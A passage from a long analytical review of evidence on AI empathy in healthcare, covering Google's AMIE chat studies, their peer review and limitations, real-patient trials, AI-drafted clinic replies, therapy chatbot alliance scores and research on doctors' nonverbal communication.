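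Nobody knows how long the penalty will last. Ovsyannikova and colleagues expect good experiences with AI to reduce it, and the smaller penalty among people who already like AI supports that expectation. But Reis, Choi and colleagues found that participants under 45 reacted more strongly than older participants against doctors who advertised their use of AI, though they had not planned to compare age groups. Familiarity may make some people more comfortable with AI and others more aware of its faults.

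Blind scores are less useful for predicting whether patients will seek out AI or act on its advice. Wenger and colleagues' participants usually chose to hear from a human even though they rated the AI's replies higher, and participants in Reis, Reis and Kunde's study were less willing to follow identical advice when they thought AI had helped write it. None of these experiments tested how patients react to learning that AI partly wrote a message from their own doctor. They might mind less, because they trust the doctor to have checked it, or more, because they had valued the message as a sign of the doctor's personal attention.

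## Simulated consultations by text chat

A single written reply gives a doctor no chance to ask what is worrying a patient and respond to the answer. Medical schools test that skill with the OSCE, in which examiners score candidates at a series of timed stations, often 8 to 12. Tu and colleagues adapted this exam to text chat to compare Google's AMIE with primary care physicians. Actors playing patients exchanged messages with the candidates in real time, but they never saw or heard each other.

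### One consultation from script to score

Two laboratories that work with medical schools in Canada and India wrote most of the scripts. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* prints one script with the resulting chats. The patient is Patricia Wilson, a 45-year-old who had chest pain two hours earlier. The answer key lists angina or a heart attack as the probable diagnosis, and gallbladder disease or indigestion as plausible alternatives. The same actor played her in a chat with AMIE and in another with a physician.

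AMIE sent six messages in the consultation. It said it was sorry to hear about the pain and asked what it felt like. The actor described a heavy pressure that had spread down the left arm and eased after about 20 minutes. AMIE asked about her age, medical history, family history, smoking and drinking. It told her that 45 was relatively young for heart problems but that her symptoms were still concerning. After she said that she smoked and that her father had had a heart attack, it explained how angina differs from heartburn and urged her to be examined in person immediately. It acknowledged that this was worrying and later wrote that it hoped she would get answers and relief soon.

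The physician sent nine messages, most of them much shorter. The physician also expressed sympathy and was glad that the pain had stopped. The physician went on to ask about nausea, breathlessness, palpitations and the effect of exertion, and learned that walking had made the pain worse and rest had relieved it. AMIE never asked about the effect of exertion. But the physician did not tell the patient what might be wrong. In the last message, the physician said that her problem needed to be "escalated" and told her to go to an emergency room if the pain came back.

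An actor comparing these two chats could find AMIE more empathetic. Both candidates offered sympathy early, but AMIE also explained its thinking and took the danger more seriously, since someone who may be having a heart attack should not wait for the pain to return. The physician asked better questions about the pain, but a patient might not notice that.

After each chat, the actor filled in a questionnaire about the consultation. AMIE and the physician each completed a form listing 3 to 10 possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, and the tests, treatment and follow-up they recommended. For Patricia Wilson, AMIE listed ten diagnoses, starting with unstable angina. The physician listed five, starting with acute coronary syndrome, a term that covers both unstable angina and heart attacks. In the final version of the study, three specialists in the relevant field read each transcript and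 form alongside the script and answer key, and scored both the conversation and the medical content.

### Results from 159 scenarios

Tu and colleagues used 159 scenarios, 20 physicians and 20 actors. The actors played each scenario twice, once with AMIE and once with a physician, in random order, and were instructed to finish each chat within 20 minutes. They were not told which chat was with AMIE, and the specialists scored the transcripts blind.

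The actors rated AMIE significantly higher on 25 of 26 criteria. The exception was the item on their relationship checklist about acknowledging mistakes. It could be compared in only 46 scenarios because it applied only if the actor had pointed out a mistake. The specialists favoured AMIE on 30 of 32 criteria. They found no significant difference in how often the candidates made things up, or in whether they gave appropriate advice about the need for a video or in-person visit. Both groups rated AMIE higher on "How empathic was the doctor?", and the specialists also rated it higher on building a relationship and responding to emotions.

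These counts make the evidence look broader than it is. The actors' 26 criteria consist of 11 questions from the GMCPQ, four from PACES and 11 yes-or-no items about the relationship, and only one mentions empathy by name. The same actor answered all 26 after each chat, so a halo effect could have influenced the answers. A count of significant results also doesn't show how large the differences were.

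The study also had far fewer physicians than scenarios. Each physician handled about eight scenarios on average, while AMIE handled all 159. A physician who typed brusquely would have lowered several scores, but the significance tests treated the 159 pairs of ratings as independent.

The specialists did not agree closely about individual chats, although Tu and colleagues describe their agreement as at least "substantial" on 31 of the 32 criteria. That description refers to the yes-or-no question of whether AMIE did at least as well as the physician, and their statistic assumes 50% agreement by chance. If AMIE nearly always ties or wins, specialists will agree on that question far more than 50% of the time without making fine judgements.

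The *Peer Review File*, which Nature published with the article, contains a more demanding comparison. For each scenario, a specialist could favour AMIE, favour the physician or score them equally. The researchers calculated how often an individual specialist's verdict matched the verdict from the three specialists' median scores, and how often random guesses with the same overall mix of verdicts would have matched it. For empathy, the two rates were 0.730 and 0.589, so

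agreement beyond chance = (0.730 − 0.589) / (1 − 0.589) ≈ 0.34

where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The other three criteria in this analysis gave similar results:

| Criterion | Specialist's match with the median verdict | Match expected by chance | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing empathy | 0.730 | 0.589 | 0.34 |
| Addressing concerns | 0.700 | 0.545 | 0.34 |
| Maintaining the patient's welfare | 0.665 | 0.515 | 0.31 |
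| Confirming understanding | 0.717 | 0.543 | 0.38 |

These figures probably overstate agreement, because each specialist's own scores helped determine the median. An average over 159 scenarios can be reliable even when single judgements are noisy, so AMIE's overall lead is credible. But one specialist's view of which candidate was more empathetic in a particular chat is weak evidence.

### What a conversation adds to a single answer

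Chats between physicians and actors averaged about 20 turns, according to the *Peer Review File*. In a chat, the patient can answer the doctor's questions and see how the doctor responds. The rater has also taken part, so they can answer "did the doctor listen to you?" from their own experience.

AMIE's higher empathy scores probably came more from what it wrote in reply than from better questioning. AMIE and the physicians took a similar number of turns and drew a similar number of words from the actors. When Tu and colleagues gave AMIE the physicians' transcripts, its diagnoses were about as accurate as those from its own chats, which suggests that the physicians had gathered the medical facts equally well. This explanation of the scores is only an inference, because a transcript can contain everything needed for a diagnosis without including what the patient fears most.

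AMIE also wrote far more words than the physicians did. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that its longer, more structured messages may have given the impression that more time went into them, and that this could explain part of its lead in empathy. Length was also a possible explanation in the comparisons of single replies.

### What an actor cannot judge

A patient actor is not ill, has no previous relationship with the doctor and risks nothing if the advice is wrong. The actor who played Patricia Wilson could safely follow the physician's advice to wait for more pain. A real patient might have been left frightened or falsely reassured.

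An anonymous reviewer in the *Peer Review File* doubted that actors could stand in for patients in deciding what matters to patients. The researchers agreed that this was a limitation of every OSCE, but argued that it affects some questions more than others. An actor may be a poor judge of whether the doctor put the patient at ease, because illness changes a person's state of mind, but can judge the doctor's politeness nearly as well as a patient can, because that question is about the doctor's behaviour.

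An actor playing a patient can judge whether a doctor acknowledged a fear that was in the script, but can't report whether the acknowledgement made the fear easier to bear. Simulated consultations are therefore better evidence about bedside manner than about the effect of empathy on patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* reports that real patients' ratings of AMIE tended to be lower than actors' ratings in the earlier studies, and suggests that limits of simulation may be one reason.

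These actors were also unusual members of the public. The researchers call them lay participants in their reply to the reviewer, but Tu and colleagues describe them as a mix of medical students, junior doctors and nurse practitioners with experience of OSCEs. They probably knew what a well-run consultation looks like, and may have rewarded a candidate for following the format they had learned.

They also wrote unusually clear messages. The actor playing Patricia Wilson described the pressure, where it spread and how long it lasted in one paragraph, then hoped this gave "a clearer picture". The reviewer pointed out that many real patients struggle to write messages or to answer clinical questions in the order a doctor finds logical. In response, the researchers had an AI play seven kinds of patient, including ones who were angry and rude, chatty, anxious or not fluent in English. AMIE's diagnoses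 stayed about as accurate with most of them but were clearly worse with patients who had poor English. The experiment measured only diagnosis, so it does not show whether AMIE's replies would stay kind and suitable with a rude or very anxious person.

The choice of cases also limits the result. Tu and colleagues left out psychiatry, children's medicine and intensive care, where conversations can be especially emotional, although medical educators already use OSCEs for counselling and end-of-life conversations. Nearly all of the original 149 scenarios involved a disease, whereas the reviewer estimated that well over 80% of the work of assessing new symptoms in primary care is ruling disease out. The researchers added ten scenarios, most without a disease, but these are too few to show how well AMIE reassures a worried person who is healthy.

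The reviewer also objected to using specialists as judges, arguing that generalists tend to communicate in a more patient-centred way and have more experience of marking these skills. The researchers replied that specialists were the strictest judges of the medical content, that the same standard applied to AMIE and the physicians, and that the actors were a better guide to the patient's experience. Specialists judging both sides could still favour AMIE if they preferred a thorough, structured style that it happened to have. But the actors also preferred AMIE, so the specialists' tastes can't explain the whole result.

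### Doctors in an unfamiliar format

The physicians probably did not perform at their best. Doctors often consult by telephone or video, but they use written messages mostly for things like repeat prescriptions and test results, not for full consultations in real time. Tu and colleagues state that their study does not represent usual practice, even in telemedicine, and that the lack of voice and visual cues may have been unfair to the physicians. The physicians had two practice sessions but no formal training in this kind of chat.

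AMIE, by contrast, was trained for this task. In each round of training, its developers generated 11,686 simulated chats in which copies of the model played the doctor, the patient and a critic. The prompt for the doctor's role described an empathetic clinician, and the critic checked for empathy and professionalism as well as medical accuracy. In the study's consultations, AMIE drafted each message and then revised it against a list of requirements that included showing empathy. The study therefore compared a system optimised for empathetic text chat with doctors who had little experience of it.

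Peter Szolovits, who signed one of the reviews in the *Peer Review File*, doubted that typing in turns would be a natural way for most patients to consult either a human or an AI. He noted that speech and video let patients show a rash or a stiff joint, and let doctors see distress and pain that patients don't put into words. The researchers replied that text had made a randomised, blinded comparison possible and was the most natural medium for a language model. Text did make the comparison cleaner, but it also kept doctors from using some of the skills they rely on. In *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026), where the doctors used video, actors gave them 0.69 for empathy on a scale from 0 to 1, almost the same as the 0.70 they gave AMIE's text chats.

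Szolovits also asked why the actors weren't asked to guess which chats were with AMIE. The study had tried to conceal this by telling both sides not to reveal whether they were human and by delaying AMIE's replies. The researchers answered that a guessing test was outside the study's purpose, and that they expected the actors could often have told the difference. The study was therefore less blind than its description suggests. An AI label usually lowers ratings, so better blinding might have increased AMIE's lead. But the medically trained actors may also have rated AMIE higher because they were impressed that a machine could run a consultation at all.

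### Later versions of AMIE

The result held when AMIE could also handle images. *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (Saab, Freyberg and colleagues, 2025) used 105 new scenarios in which actors could upload photographs of skin problems, heart tracings or medical documents during the chat. In each scenario, the same actor again consulted AMIE and one of 19 physicians in random order, for a total of 210 consultations. The actors rated AMIE higher than the physicians for empathy, rapport, listening and politeness (P < .01 for each). They were also more willing to return to AMIE in all three groups of scenarios.

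This version used Gemini 2.0 Flash instead of PaLM 2, so the earlier lead did not depend on one language model. The developers also changed their approach by putting a publicly available model inside a framework that guided it through taking a history, presenting a diagnosis and answering questions. In their tests, the framework improved diagnosis and information gathering, but the tests did not measure its effect on empathy.

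The second study repeats much of the first one's design, including its weaknesses. It also came from Google, used rating criteria from the earlier study, and had physicians and actors in Canada and India communicate by typing. Its agreement with the first study makes a chance result unlikely, but it can't show how the comparison would turn out with real patients, or with doctors who are used to chat.

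*Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, which appeared in Nature in June 2026, extends the simulations to a series of visits. It focuses mainly on treatment planning, and AMIE consults clinical guidelines and produces a plan for each stage of care. These scenarios come closer to a clinical relationship because the system has to take account of earlier visits and plans. But the format can test memory of past care much better than it can test trust, because an actor who returns after a scripted interval has not spent that time living with the treatment or wondering whether to trust the doctor.

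The supplement to that study also gives a reason for caution about automatic ratings of these conversations. When the researchers asked a Gemini model to compare AI-generated treatment plans with reference plans, it preferred the generated ones in 75% to 95% of comparisons on average, which they attribute partly to a known bias of AI judges towards AI text. In the first AMIE study, AMIE itself was an additional judge of empathy, and its judgements matched the specialists' median slightly more often than individual specialists' judgements did (0.761 against 0.730). Its agreement with these specialists is reassuring, but doesn't show whether both favour long and orderly messages.

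### System, rater or task

Chatbots other than AMIE may not show empathy throughout a consultation. AIPatient Arena, a 2026 study of widely used models, lists limited empathy among their recurrent failures. This finding is compatible with AMIE's success because AMIE's developers designed it for medical conversations, while a general-purpose model may write a warm first reply and then lose track of the patient's worries over many turns. A model can also score higher than a doctor who types brief questions and still fall short of a good standard of empathy.

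Actors and specialists both favoured AMIE in the simulations, so the type of rater seems to matter less there. It matters more when applying the results to real patients, because neither group was seeking care.

Having to type in an unfamiliar format probably accounts for a good part of the gap between the physicians and AMIE. These studies can't show how much, because they changed the scenarios and the model but not the format. Tu and colleagues suggest testing whether physicians improve with practice or a dedicated training programme. There is some reason to expect they would, since the Japanese intensive care specialists, who set out to be empathetic, roughly matched GPT-5.

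## Real patients who used AI in their care

In 2025, researchers from Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center tested AMIE at a primary care clinic in Boston. The patients who typed to it had real complaints and were due to see a clinician about them within days. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues described the study in a March 2026 preprint, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, and The Lancet published a peer-reviewed version in October.

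### How the Boston study worked

During the study, which ran from April to November, the clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent care visits, meaning prompt appointments for new problems that weren't emergencies. The researchers invited adults who were already patients of the clinic, had English as their main language, had a single complaint and could use a laptop or desktop computer. They excluded pregnant patients and people with mental health complaints. Patients received $25 for the chat, and the researchers raised the payment to $50 when recruitment was slow.

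Of the 140 people who agreed by phone to take part, 114 started a chat, 100 finished it, and 98 then attended their appointment. The analysis covers those 98, who were younger than the clinic's usual urgent care patients. About half were under 50, whereas people over 60 made more than half of all urgent care visits. Roughly a quarter of the 98 had already asked a chatbot about their own health.

The chat took place up to five days before the appointment. AMIE, now running on Google's Gemini 2.5 models, asked about the complaint, summarized what it had gathered and invited corrections. It then presented possible diagnoses for the patient to discuss with the clinician, but was instructed to leave treatment to that clinician. A physician watched each chat live through a video call in which the patient shared their screen. This physician talked to the patient as soon as the chat ended, and the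 patient then filled in a questionnaire about AMIE. The clinician handling the appointment received the transcript and a summary.

The researchers had to exclude two people partway through their chats. Each wanted to discuss something other than the complaint in their record, related to pregnancy in one case and mental health in the other. Drawing out a patient's real reason for a visit is part of clinical empathy. AMIE may have drawn out these reasons, or the patients may have volunteered them. Either way, the ratings leave out two conversations that would have been a good test of this skill.

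### Clinicians' scores and patients' scores

Eight internists rated the transcripts, with three reading each one. The table shows how many of the 98 chats received each median rating.

| Criterion | Very favourable | Favourable | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addressing concerns | 98 | 0 | 0 |
| Confirming understanding | 96 | 2 | 0 |
| Maintaining the patient's welfare | 96 | 1 | 1 |
| Showing empathy | 92 | 5 | 1 |
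| Responding to emotions | 87 | 9 | 2 |
| Fostering the relationship | 85 | 12 | 1 |

With scores this close to the top of the scale, it is hard to tell which chats were better than others. The raters were also coauthors of the study, and they knew from the wording of the questions ("how empathic was the AI?") that they were judging an AI. They had no doctors' conversations to rate alongside AMIE's, so we don't know whether they would have given a competent colleague the same marks.

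Patients also answered the first four questions in the table, and rated AMIE lower than the internists did on all four. Most patients still gave favourable or very favourable ratings. Brodeur and colleagues cite earlier research in which patients' and physicians' views of the same consultation were only weakly related.

That explains why the two sets of ratings differ, but not why the patients were the stricter group. In the English general practices that Burt and colleagues studied, patients were more generous than the physicians who watched the films, possibly because they didn't like to criticize their own doctor. People may not mind criticizing a chatbot. The internists may also have rewarded thorough history-taking, which looks impressive on the page, while a patient with a painful back may mostly notice all the questions. The study didn't test either explanation.

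### Confidentiality, honesty and coming back

Patients also completed the GMCPQ, the British questionnaire that earlier AMIE studies had given to actors. They rated AMIE well for politeness, listening, explaining and putting them at ease, but fewer than half agreed that it would keep their information confidential, or that it was honest and trustworthy. Neutral answers were unusually common on these two questions, while unfavourable answers stayed below 10% on every question.

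A neutral answer about confidentiality may have been accurate. These patients knew that a physician was watching their screen and that their clinician would get the transcript. They probably had little idea what a technology company does with a chat, whereas patients can rely on professional rules, and perhaps years of experience, when they talk to a doctor. In interviews, patients said they worried about data privacy and wanted to know more about how the system handled their information.

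Trust ratings also showed the clearest difference between real patients and actors. Brodeur and colleagues describe the patients' trust ratings as consistently worse than those in the simulations, and their other ratings as broadly consistent with them. This may be because an actor who discloses a scripted sexual infection or drinking habit loses nothing if the information leaks.

More than 20% of patients chose "cannot rate" or "does not apply" for each of four other questions. Two were about treatment, which AMIE was not allowed to provide, so those responses are understandable. The other two asked whether patients were confident in AMIE's ability to provide care and whether they would be completely happy to interact with it again. The researchers consider these less applicable to the setting as well. That is reasonable for the question about confidence, but less so for the one about using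 AMIE again, which anyone who has finished a chat can answer in principle. Perhaps patients saw the chat as a one-off task before the appointment and had never thought about using AMIE again.

These questions come closer to measuring the clinical relationship than the ones about manner. A patient can find someone empathetic after ten minutes, but a relationship requires the patient to come back, to disclose things that could embarrass or harm them, and to follow advice they can't check for themselves. Someone who doubts that a conversation is private may leave out the most important fact. High ratings for politeness and listening, combined with uncertainty about honesty, suggest that bedside manner is good but the relationship is unproven.

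The non-answers also affect how to read the summary of the results. The preprint reports mostly favourable ratings on all but two GMCPQ questions, but it leaves out people who couldn't rate. About 89 of the 98 patients returned the questionnaire. Suppose that 18 of them, just over 20%, could not rate a question. Among the remaining 71, a majority could be as few as 36, and

36 / 89 ≈ 40%

of those who returned the questionnaire. This figure is only an illustration. It would be lower if more patients could not rate the question, and higher if those who did rate it were favourable by more than a bare majority. Still, the statement that most patients would be happy to use AMIE again is weaker than it sounds.

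### The conversation before the questionnaire

The physician who watched the chat had instructions to address any concerns afterwards, clarify information and correct AMIE's mistakes. The patient rated AMIE only after receiving this attention from a doctor who had followed the whole conversation.

Although the questions named the chatbot, a person who feels calmer after both conversations can't easily tell how much the first one contributed. Patients may also have been reluctant to criticize a system that a friendly doctor had just helped them with. Both effects would raise AMIE's scores. A doctor who pointed out an error could have lowered them, especially on honesty, but corrections were rare. The preprint mentions remarks by the supervising physician in three chats. In one, the physician asked more about symptoms to rule out an emergency; in another, explained when to seek emergency care;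 and in the third, corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), which covers the Lancet version, reports that physicians corrected or added to up to six chats.

No physician had to stop a chat for safety reasons. This is good evidence about supervised use, but patients who know a doctor is watching may feel safer and behave differently than they would alone at home. A later study could measure the effect of the debrief by randomly assigning half the patients to complete the questionnaire before it, except when the physician has spotted something urgent.

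### Can AI improve the relationship with the doctor?

Google announced the Lancet article in a post titled *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*, written by one of the article's senior authors (Schaekermann, 2026). The idea is plausible because if a patient has already told a chatbot the whole story, the clinician can spend less of the visit collecting facts and more of it talking about what to do.

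In interviews, the ten clinicians who had seen the most study patients said that patients arrived with their thoughts in order, that visits shifted from gathering information to checking it, and that they could build rapport sooner. They compared AMIE's summaries to the work of a third-year medical student. Many of the 20 patients interviewed called AMIE empathetic and human-like. Patients said that they felt understood, without the pressure they often felt in clinical settings, and that the chat had helped them communicate with their clinician.

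But the study had no comparison group, so nobody knows how these visits would have gone without AMIE. When the preprint came out, Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) acknowledged in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* that the design could not support quantitative claims about AMIE's benefit over the usual workflow. A paper questionnaire, or a nurse who spent the same time with the patient, might have helped just as much.

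The study also barely measured the relationship. After the appointment, patients rated whether the clinician seemed well informed and asked thoughtful questions, whether they had to repeat themselves, and whether the visit was more efficient than it would have been without AI, which they could only guess. The questionnaire had no questions about whether they trusted the clinician more or felt the clinician knew them better. Many patients may not have seen their regular doctor, since the clinic assigned urgent appointments to whichever clinician was free.

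The researchers planned to interview patients after the appointment, but so many dropped out that they moved later interviews to immediately after the chat. Those patients could describe AMIE but not its effect on the visit, which had not happened yet. Clinicians returned surveys for 60 of the 98 visits, but for 16 of those they had not had a chance to read the transcript or summary. They found the material helpful in 33 of the remaining 44 visits, which is 75% of the 44 but only about a third of all 98.

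Patients' general attitudes to AI improved after the chat and stayed higher after the appointment. This is a real change within the same people, but the scale measures views of AI, such as whether it is impressive or dangerous, not views of any doctor. The improvement is also consistent with their doubts about AMIE's honesty, because people can be impressed by a system they don't fully trust.

The headline's "could" is therefore fair, but "suggests" somewhat overstates the evidence. The Boston study gives a reason to run a randomized trial that measures trust in the clinician, ideally over several visits. Brodeur and colleagues cite a randomized trial by Tao and colleagues in which a chatbot took patients' histories before specialist appointments, which made consultations more efficient and improved perceived coordination of care. A more efficient consultation leaves time for a better conversation,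 but a busy clinic might use that time to see another patient.

### Comparisons rated by the patients themselves

A French trial compared AI-assisted medical chats with standard care. Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Medical AI*, added a chatbot called Mo to the medical advice chat of the health insurer Alan and randomized 926 cases. A physician reviewed each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes. Patients rated the AI-assisted chats slightly clearer than standard care (3.73 against 3.62 out of 4) and slightly more satisfying (4.58 against 4.42 out of 5). They rated trust and empathy about the same for both.

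This result deserves more weight than its modest size suggests. The patients were asking about their own health, and they compared Mo with doctors who were used to working by chat, unlike the physicians in the AMIE simulations. Under these conditions, the AI's large lead in empathy disappeared. However, scores were near the top of the scale, which left little room for a difference, and the patients had agreed to use an AI, so people who dislike the idea are missing from the sample.

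*Outpatient reception via collaboration between nurses and a large language model* (Wan, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested AI help at a hospital reception desk in China. The study randomized 2,164 people to nurses alone or to nurses working with a chatbot developed from recorded reception-desk conversations. Patients rated their satisfaction at an average of 3.91 with the chatbot and 3.39 without it. Raters, rather than the patients, judged the empathy of the responses, which scored 4.14 with the chatbot and 3.27 without it.

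Dividing each gap by the average spread of its scores puts the two on one scale:

satisfaction, from patients: 0.52 / 1.03 ≈ 0.50

empathy, from raters: 0.87 / 1.11 ≈ 0.78

Patients judged the AI-assisted service better by a medium amount, which is good evidence that it worked better for them but doesn't show that they noticed more empathy. They may have been pleased to get a complete answer the first time, since the share of exchanges in which someone had to repeat a question or answer fell from 14.4% to 3.2%. Reception encounters are also brief and practical, with little opportunity to form a relationship. Because nurses took part in both groups, the trial compares two ways of supporting patients with human help available, not a machine with a person.

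### AI-drafted replies in patient portals

Many patients now encounter AI in messages from their own clinic, often without noticing. Software drafts a reply to a patient's question, and the clinician can edit, send or ignore it. Ayers and colleagues had this use in mind when they compared ChatGPT's replies with those of doctors on Reddit.

Studies of these tools have mostly measured their effects on clinicians. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) followed 162 clinicians at Stanford for five weeks. On average, the clinicians used the drafts for 20% of replies. They spent no less time on messages, but they reported less mental burden and exhaustion. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) found that physicians at the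 University of California San Diego who had access to drafts spent about 22% more time reading messages, and the replies they sent were about 18% longer. Their time spent replying did not change significantly.

Neither study surveyed recipients on whether they felt understood, trusted the answer or followed it. The longer replies might seem more caring, since length tends to raise empathy scores, but might also contain advice the clinician would not have thought necessary. Clinicians also used the drafts at a low rate. If they choose drafts mainly for routine questions, a patient with a frightening result usually still gets a reply written from scratch, and a blind comparison of AI drafts with doctors' replies would then overstate what the tool changes.

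The clinician's relief could help patients indirectly, since a less exhausted doctor may be kinder in the next appointment. But a patient who reads a warm message may believe the doctor spent time on it, and members of Duke's patient committee were slightly less satisfied with such messages when the label named an AI. A health system could test which matters more by randomly assigning clinicians to receive AI drafts or not, then asking their patients months later how much they trust the doctor and how willing they are to raise a difficult subject.

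### A bond with a chatbot

Mental health researchers have given chatbot users the Working Alliance Inventory, a psychotherapy questionnaire about goals, tasks and the bond between patient and therapist. Studies of psychotherapy link higher scores with better results, so developers want to show that their software can get high scores too.

In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, with 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. For four weeks, 106 of them had access to Therabot and the other 104 were on a waiting list. Symptoms improved more in the Therabot group, with a large effect on depression. Users spent more than six hours with the chatbot on average. On a short version of the Working Alliance Inventory, they rated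 their alliance with it about as highly as patients in other studies had rated theirs with human therapists.

Unlike the symptom results, the alliance result does not come from a randomized comparison. People on a waiting list have no therapist to rate, so the researchers compared Therabot's scores with published scores from different patients in different treatments. People may also expect little warmth from a machine and rate it generously when it exceeds that expectation. Brodeur and colleagues note that staff monitored all of Therabot's responses and contacted users when a response was inappropriate or raised a safety concern, so this software also had human supervision.

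*Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established With a Digital Conversational Agent* (2021), by Darcy, Daniels and colleagues, studied 36,070 users of Woebot, a chatbot that delivered text written in advance by people. The users' bond scores were also in the range published for human therapy. The researchers worked for Woebot's developer, and people who disliked the app had probably stopped using it. Even so, if a scripted program can score in the same range as a human therapist, a high score doesn't require the other party to understand anything.

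Questionnaire items about goals and tasks make sense for software, because a user can judge whether the chatbot is working on the problem they care about. Items about the bond are about whether the therapist likes and appreciates the client, and would still care about them if the client did something the therapist disapproved of. A client's beliefs about these things could be wrong when the therapist is human. For example, a client might feel liked by a therapist who is bored, and later discover the mistake.

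Chatbot users who agree with "it cares about me" may believe it literally, or they may mean that the chatbot writes as if it cared, or that they feel cared for while using it even though they know it is a program. These answers all get the same score. Chatbots and therapists can therefore have the same average score even if the questionnaire measures different things for each. To show that the averages are comparable, researchers would need evidence that the items relate to one another, and to later improvement, in the same way for both.

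Feeling accepted still matters. A person who feels accepted may say things they have never told anyone, and saying them may help whether the listener is a person or an AI. For some users, part of a chatbot's appeal was that it wasn't a person. Brodeur and colleagues cite interviews by Moore and colleagues in which some users of a health system's chatbot trusted it more because it didn't judge them, particularly people from groups with historical reasons to distrust healthcare.

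The clinical relationship also includes what the clinician does when the patient is not there. A therapist can remember a client between sessions, worry about a missed appointment and answer to a professional body for bad care. Software can store the history and send a reminder, but a company or clinic has to take responsibility for the care. Researchers could use a questionnaire to ask users who they think would notice if they got worse and who would act on it, because the bond items don't cover this part of the relationship.

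## What voice, face and touch add when both parties are human

Doctors and patients who meet in person communicate through tone of voice, pauses, facial expression, gaze, posture and touch as well as words. Patients judge a doctor partly by these nonverbal cues, and doctors use them to tell how a patient feels. A score for written empathy doesn't measure these cues, so it misses whatever they add to the words.

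### Warmth, gaze and touch

Henry, Fuhrel-Forbis and colleagues (2012), in *Association between nonverbal communication during clinical interactions and outcomes*, reviewed 26 observational studies of real consultations. Patients were more satisfied with clinicians whose nonverbal behaviour showed more warmth and better listening. They were less satisfied with nurses who behaved negatively, but negative behaviour by physicians made no clear difference (P = .505). About two thirds of the studies measured satisfaction, but only about six measured mental health and five physical health.

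Observational studies can't show whether a doctor's warmth makes patients more satisfied or agreeable patients bring out that warmth. A review in psychiatry, *What can clinicians do to improve outcomes across psychiatric treatments*, describes a study of psychiatrists and patients with schizophrenia. When the psychiatrists gestured more and sat more openly, so did the patients, who were also more satisfied and had fewer symptoms. The psychiatrists' behaviour may have helped, but people with fewer symptoms may also be easier to relax with.

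Experiments avoid this problem by controlling the doctor's behaviour. In *Empathic nonverbal behavior increases ratings of both warmth and competence*, people rated doctors as warmer and more competent when the doctors displayed empathic body language. But the researchers changed six cues at once, so the results can't show how much eye contact or any other single cue contributed.

Touch is the cue that a written message is least able to convey. *Quality communication can improve patient-centred health outcomes among older patients* covers seven studies, five of which looked at touch. In one, a handshake or a pat on the shoulder, forearm or hand improved well-being, self-esteem and life satisfaction. But according to *Patient Attitudes towards Physician Nonverbal Behaviors during Consultancy*, general practitioners may avoid touching patients outside an examination for fear that patients will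 misinterpret it.

Claims that nonverbal communication improves recovery need more caution. MDedge's *How your body language affects patient care* reports that patients' functioning improved more when their physical therapists smiled, nodded and kept eye contact. But *More than Rehabilitation*, an August 2026 review of the physiotherapy literature, found little direct evidence linking nonverbal communication to objective outcomes. None of the studies it reviewed tested whether training clinicians in these skills helps patients recover.

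### Surgeons' voices and malpractice claims

In most of this research, a doctor who sounds kinder may also say kinder things. Ambady, LaPlante and colleagues (2002), in *Surgeons' tone of voice*, isolated tone by filtering out the words. They used recordings of routine visits from *Physician-patient communication* (1997), which had linked what primary care physicians said to their history of malpractice claims but found no such link for surgeons.

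For each of 57 surgeons, the team chose the visits of the most and least satisfied patients. They took ten seconds of the surgeon's speech from the first minute of each visit and ten from the last, for a total of 40 seconds per surgeon. A filter then removed the high frequencies that listeners need to recognize words but kept pitch, speed and rhythm. Six students rated the filtered clips for qualities such as warmth, dominance and concern, and six others rated the unfiltered clips.

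Surgeons whose voices were rated as more dominant were more likely to have a history of malpractice claims. After adjustment for what the surgeons said, each additional unit of dominance was associated with 2.74 times the odds of a claims history (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 6.43). Each additional unit of concern or anxiety in the voice was associated with about half the odds (0.46, 95% confidence interval 0.21 to 1.01). A warm and professional tone showed no clear relationship with claims, but the confidence interval was wide (0.18 to 7.01), so the study could have missed a large effect in either direction.

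The sample was small for a statistical model with seven predictors. It included 36 surgeons with at least two claims and 21 with none, which is three surgeons without claims per predictor. A common rule of thumb is about ten, so the odds ratios could change a good deal in a new sample. The surgeons were also recorded after the claims. Ambady and colleagues doubt that being sued would make a surgeon sound more dominant and less concerned, but they can't rule it out.

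A malpractice claim is also an indirect measure of empathy, since patients usually file one only when something has gone wrong. The study gives fair evidence that listeners hear something relevant in a surgeon's tone that a transcript would omit, but much weaker evidence that a gentler tone would prevent claims.

### Reading what the other person feels

The doctor also has to understand the patient. Hall and Schmid Mast (2007), in *Sources of Accuracy in the Empathic Accuracy Paradigm*, measured how well people can understand someone else from different cues. They recorded pairs of students on video arguing about which films had been the most influential. Afterwards the students watched their recordings and wrote down what they remembered thinking or feeling at particular moments.

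Another 197 students then tried to guess these thoughts and feelings from 16 excerpts, each about half a minute long. Some watched the video with sound, while others had only the sound, a transcript or the silent video. Coders gave each guess up to 2 points, so the highest possible total was 32. The columns show average scores under two sets of instructions.

| Material | Asked for thoughts and feelings | Asked for feelings |
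|---|---|---|
| Video with sound | 9.06 | 9.00 |
| Sound only | 8.86 | 7.94 |
| Transcript | 6.12 | 6.38 |
| Silent video | 4.15 | 5.38 |

Guesses that the researchers had shuffled among the excerpts scored 1.89 on average, which gives an estimate of chance. With the first set of instructions, readers of the transcript therefore achieved

(6.12 − 1.89) / (9.06 − 1.89) ≈ 0.59

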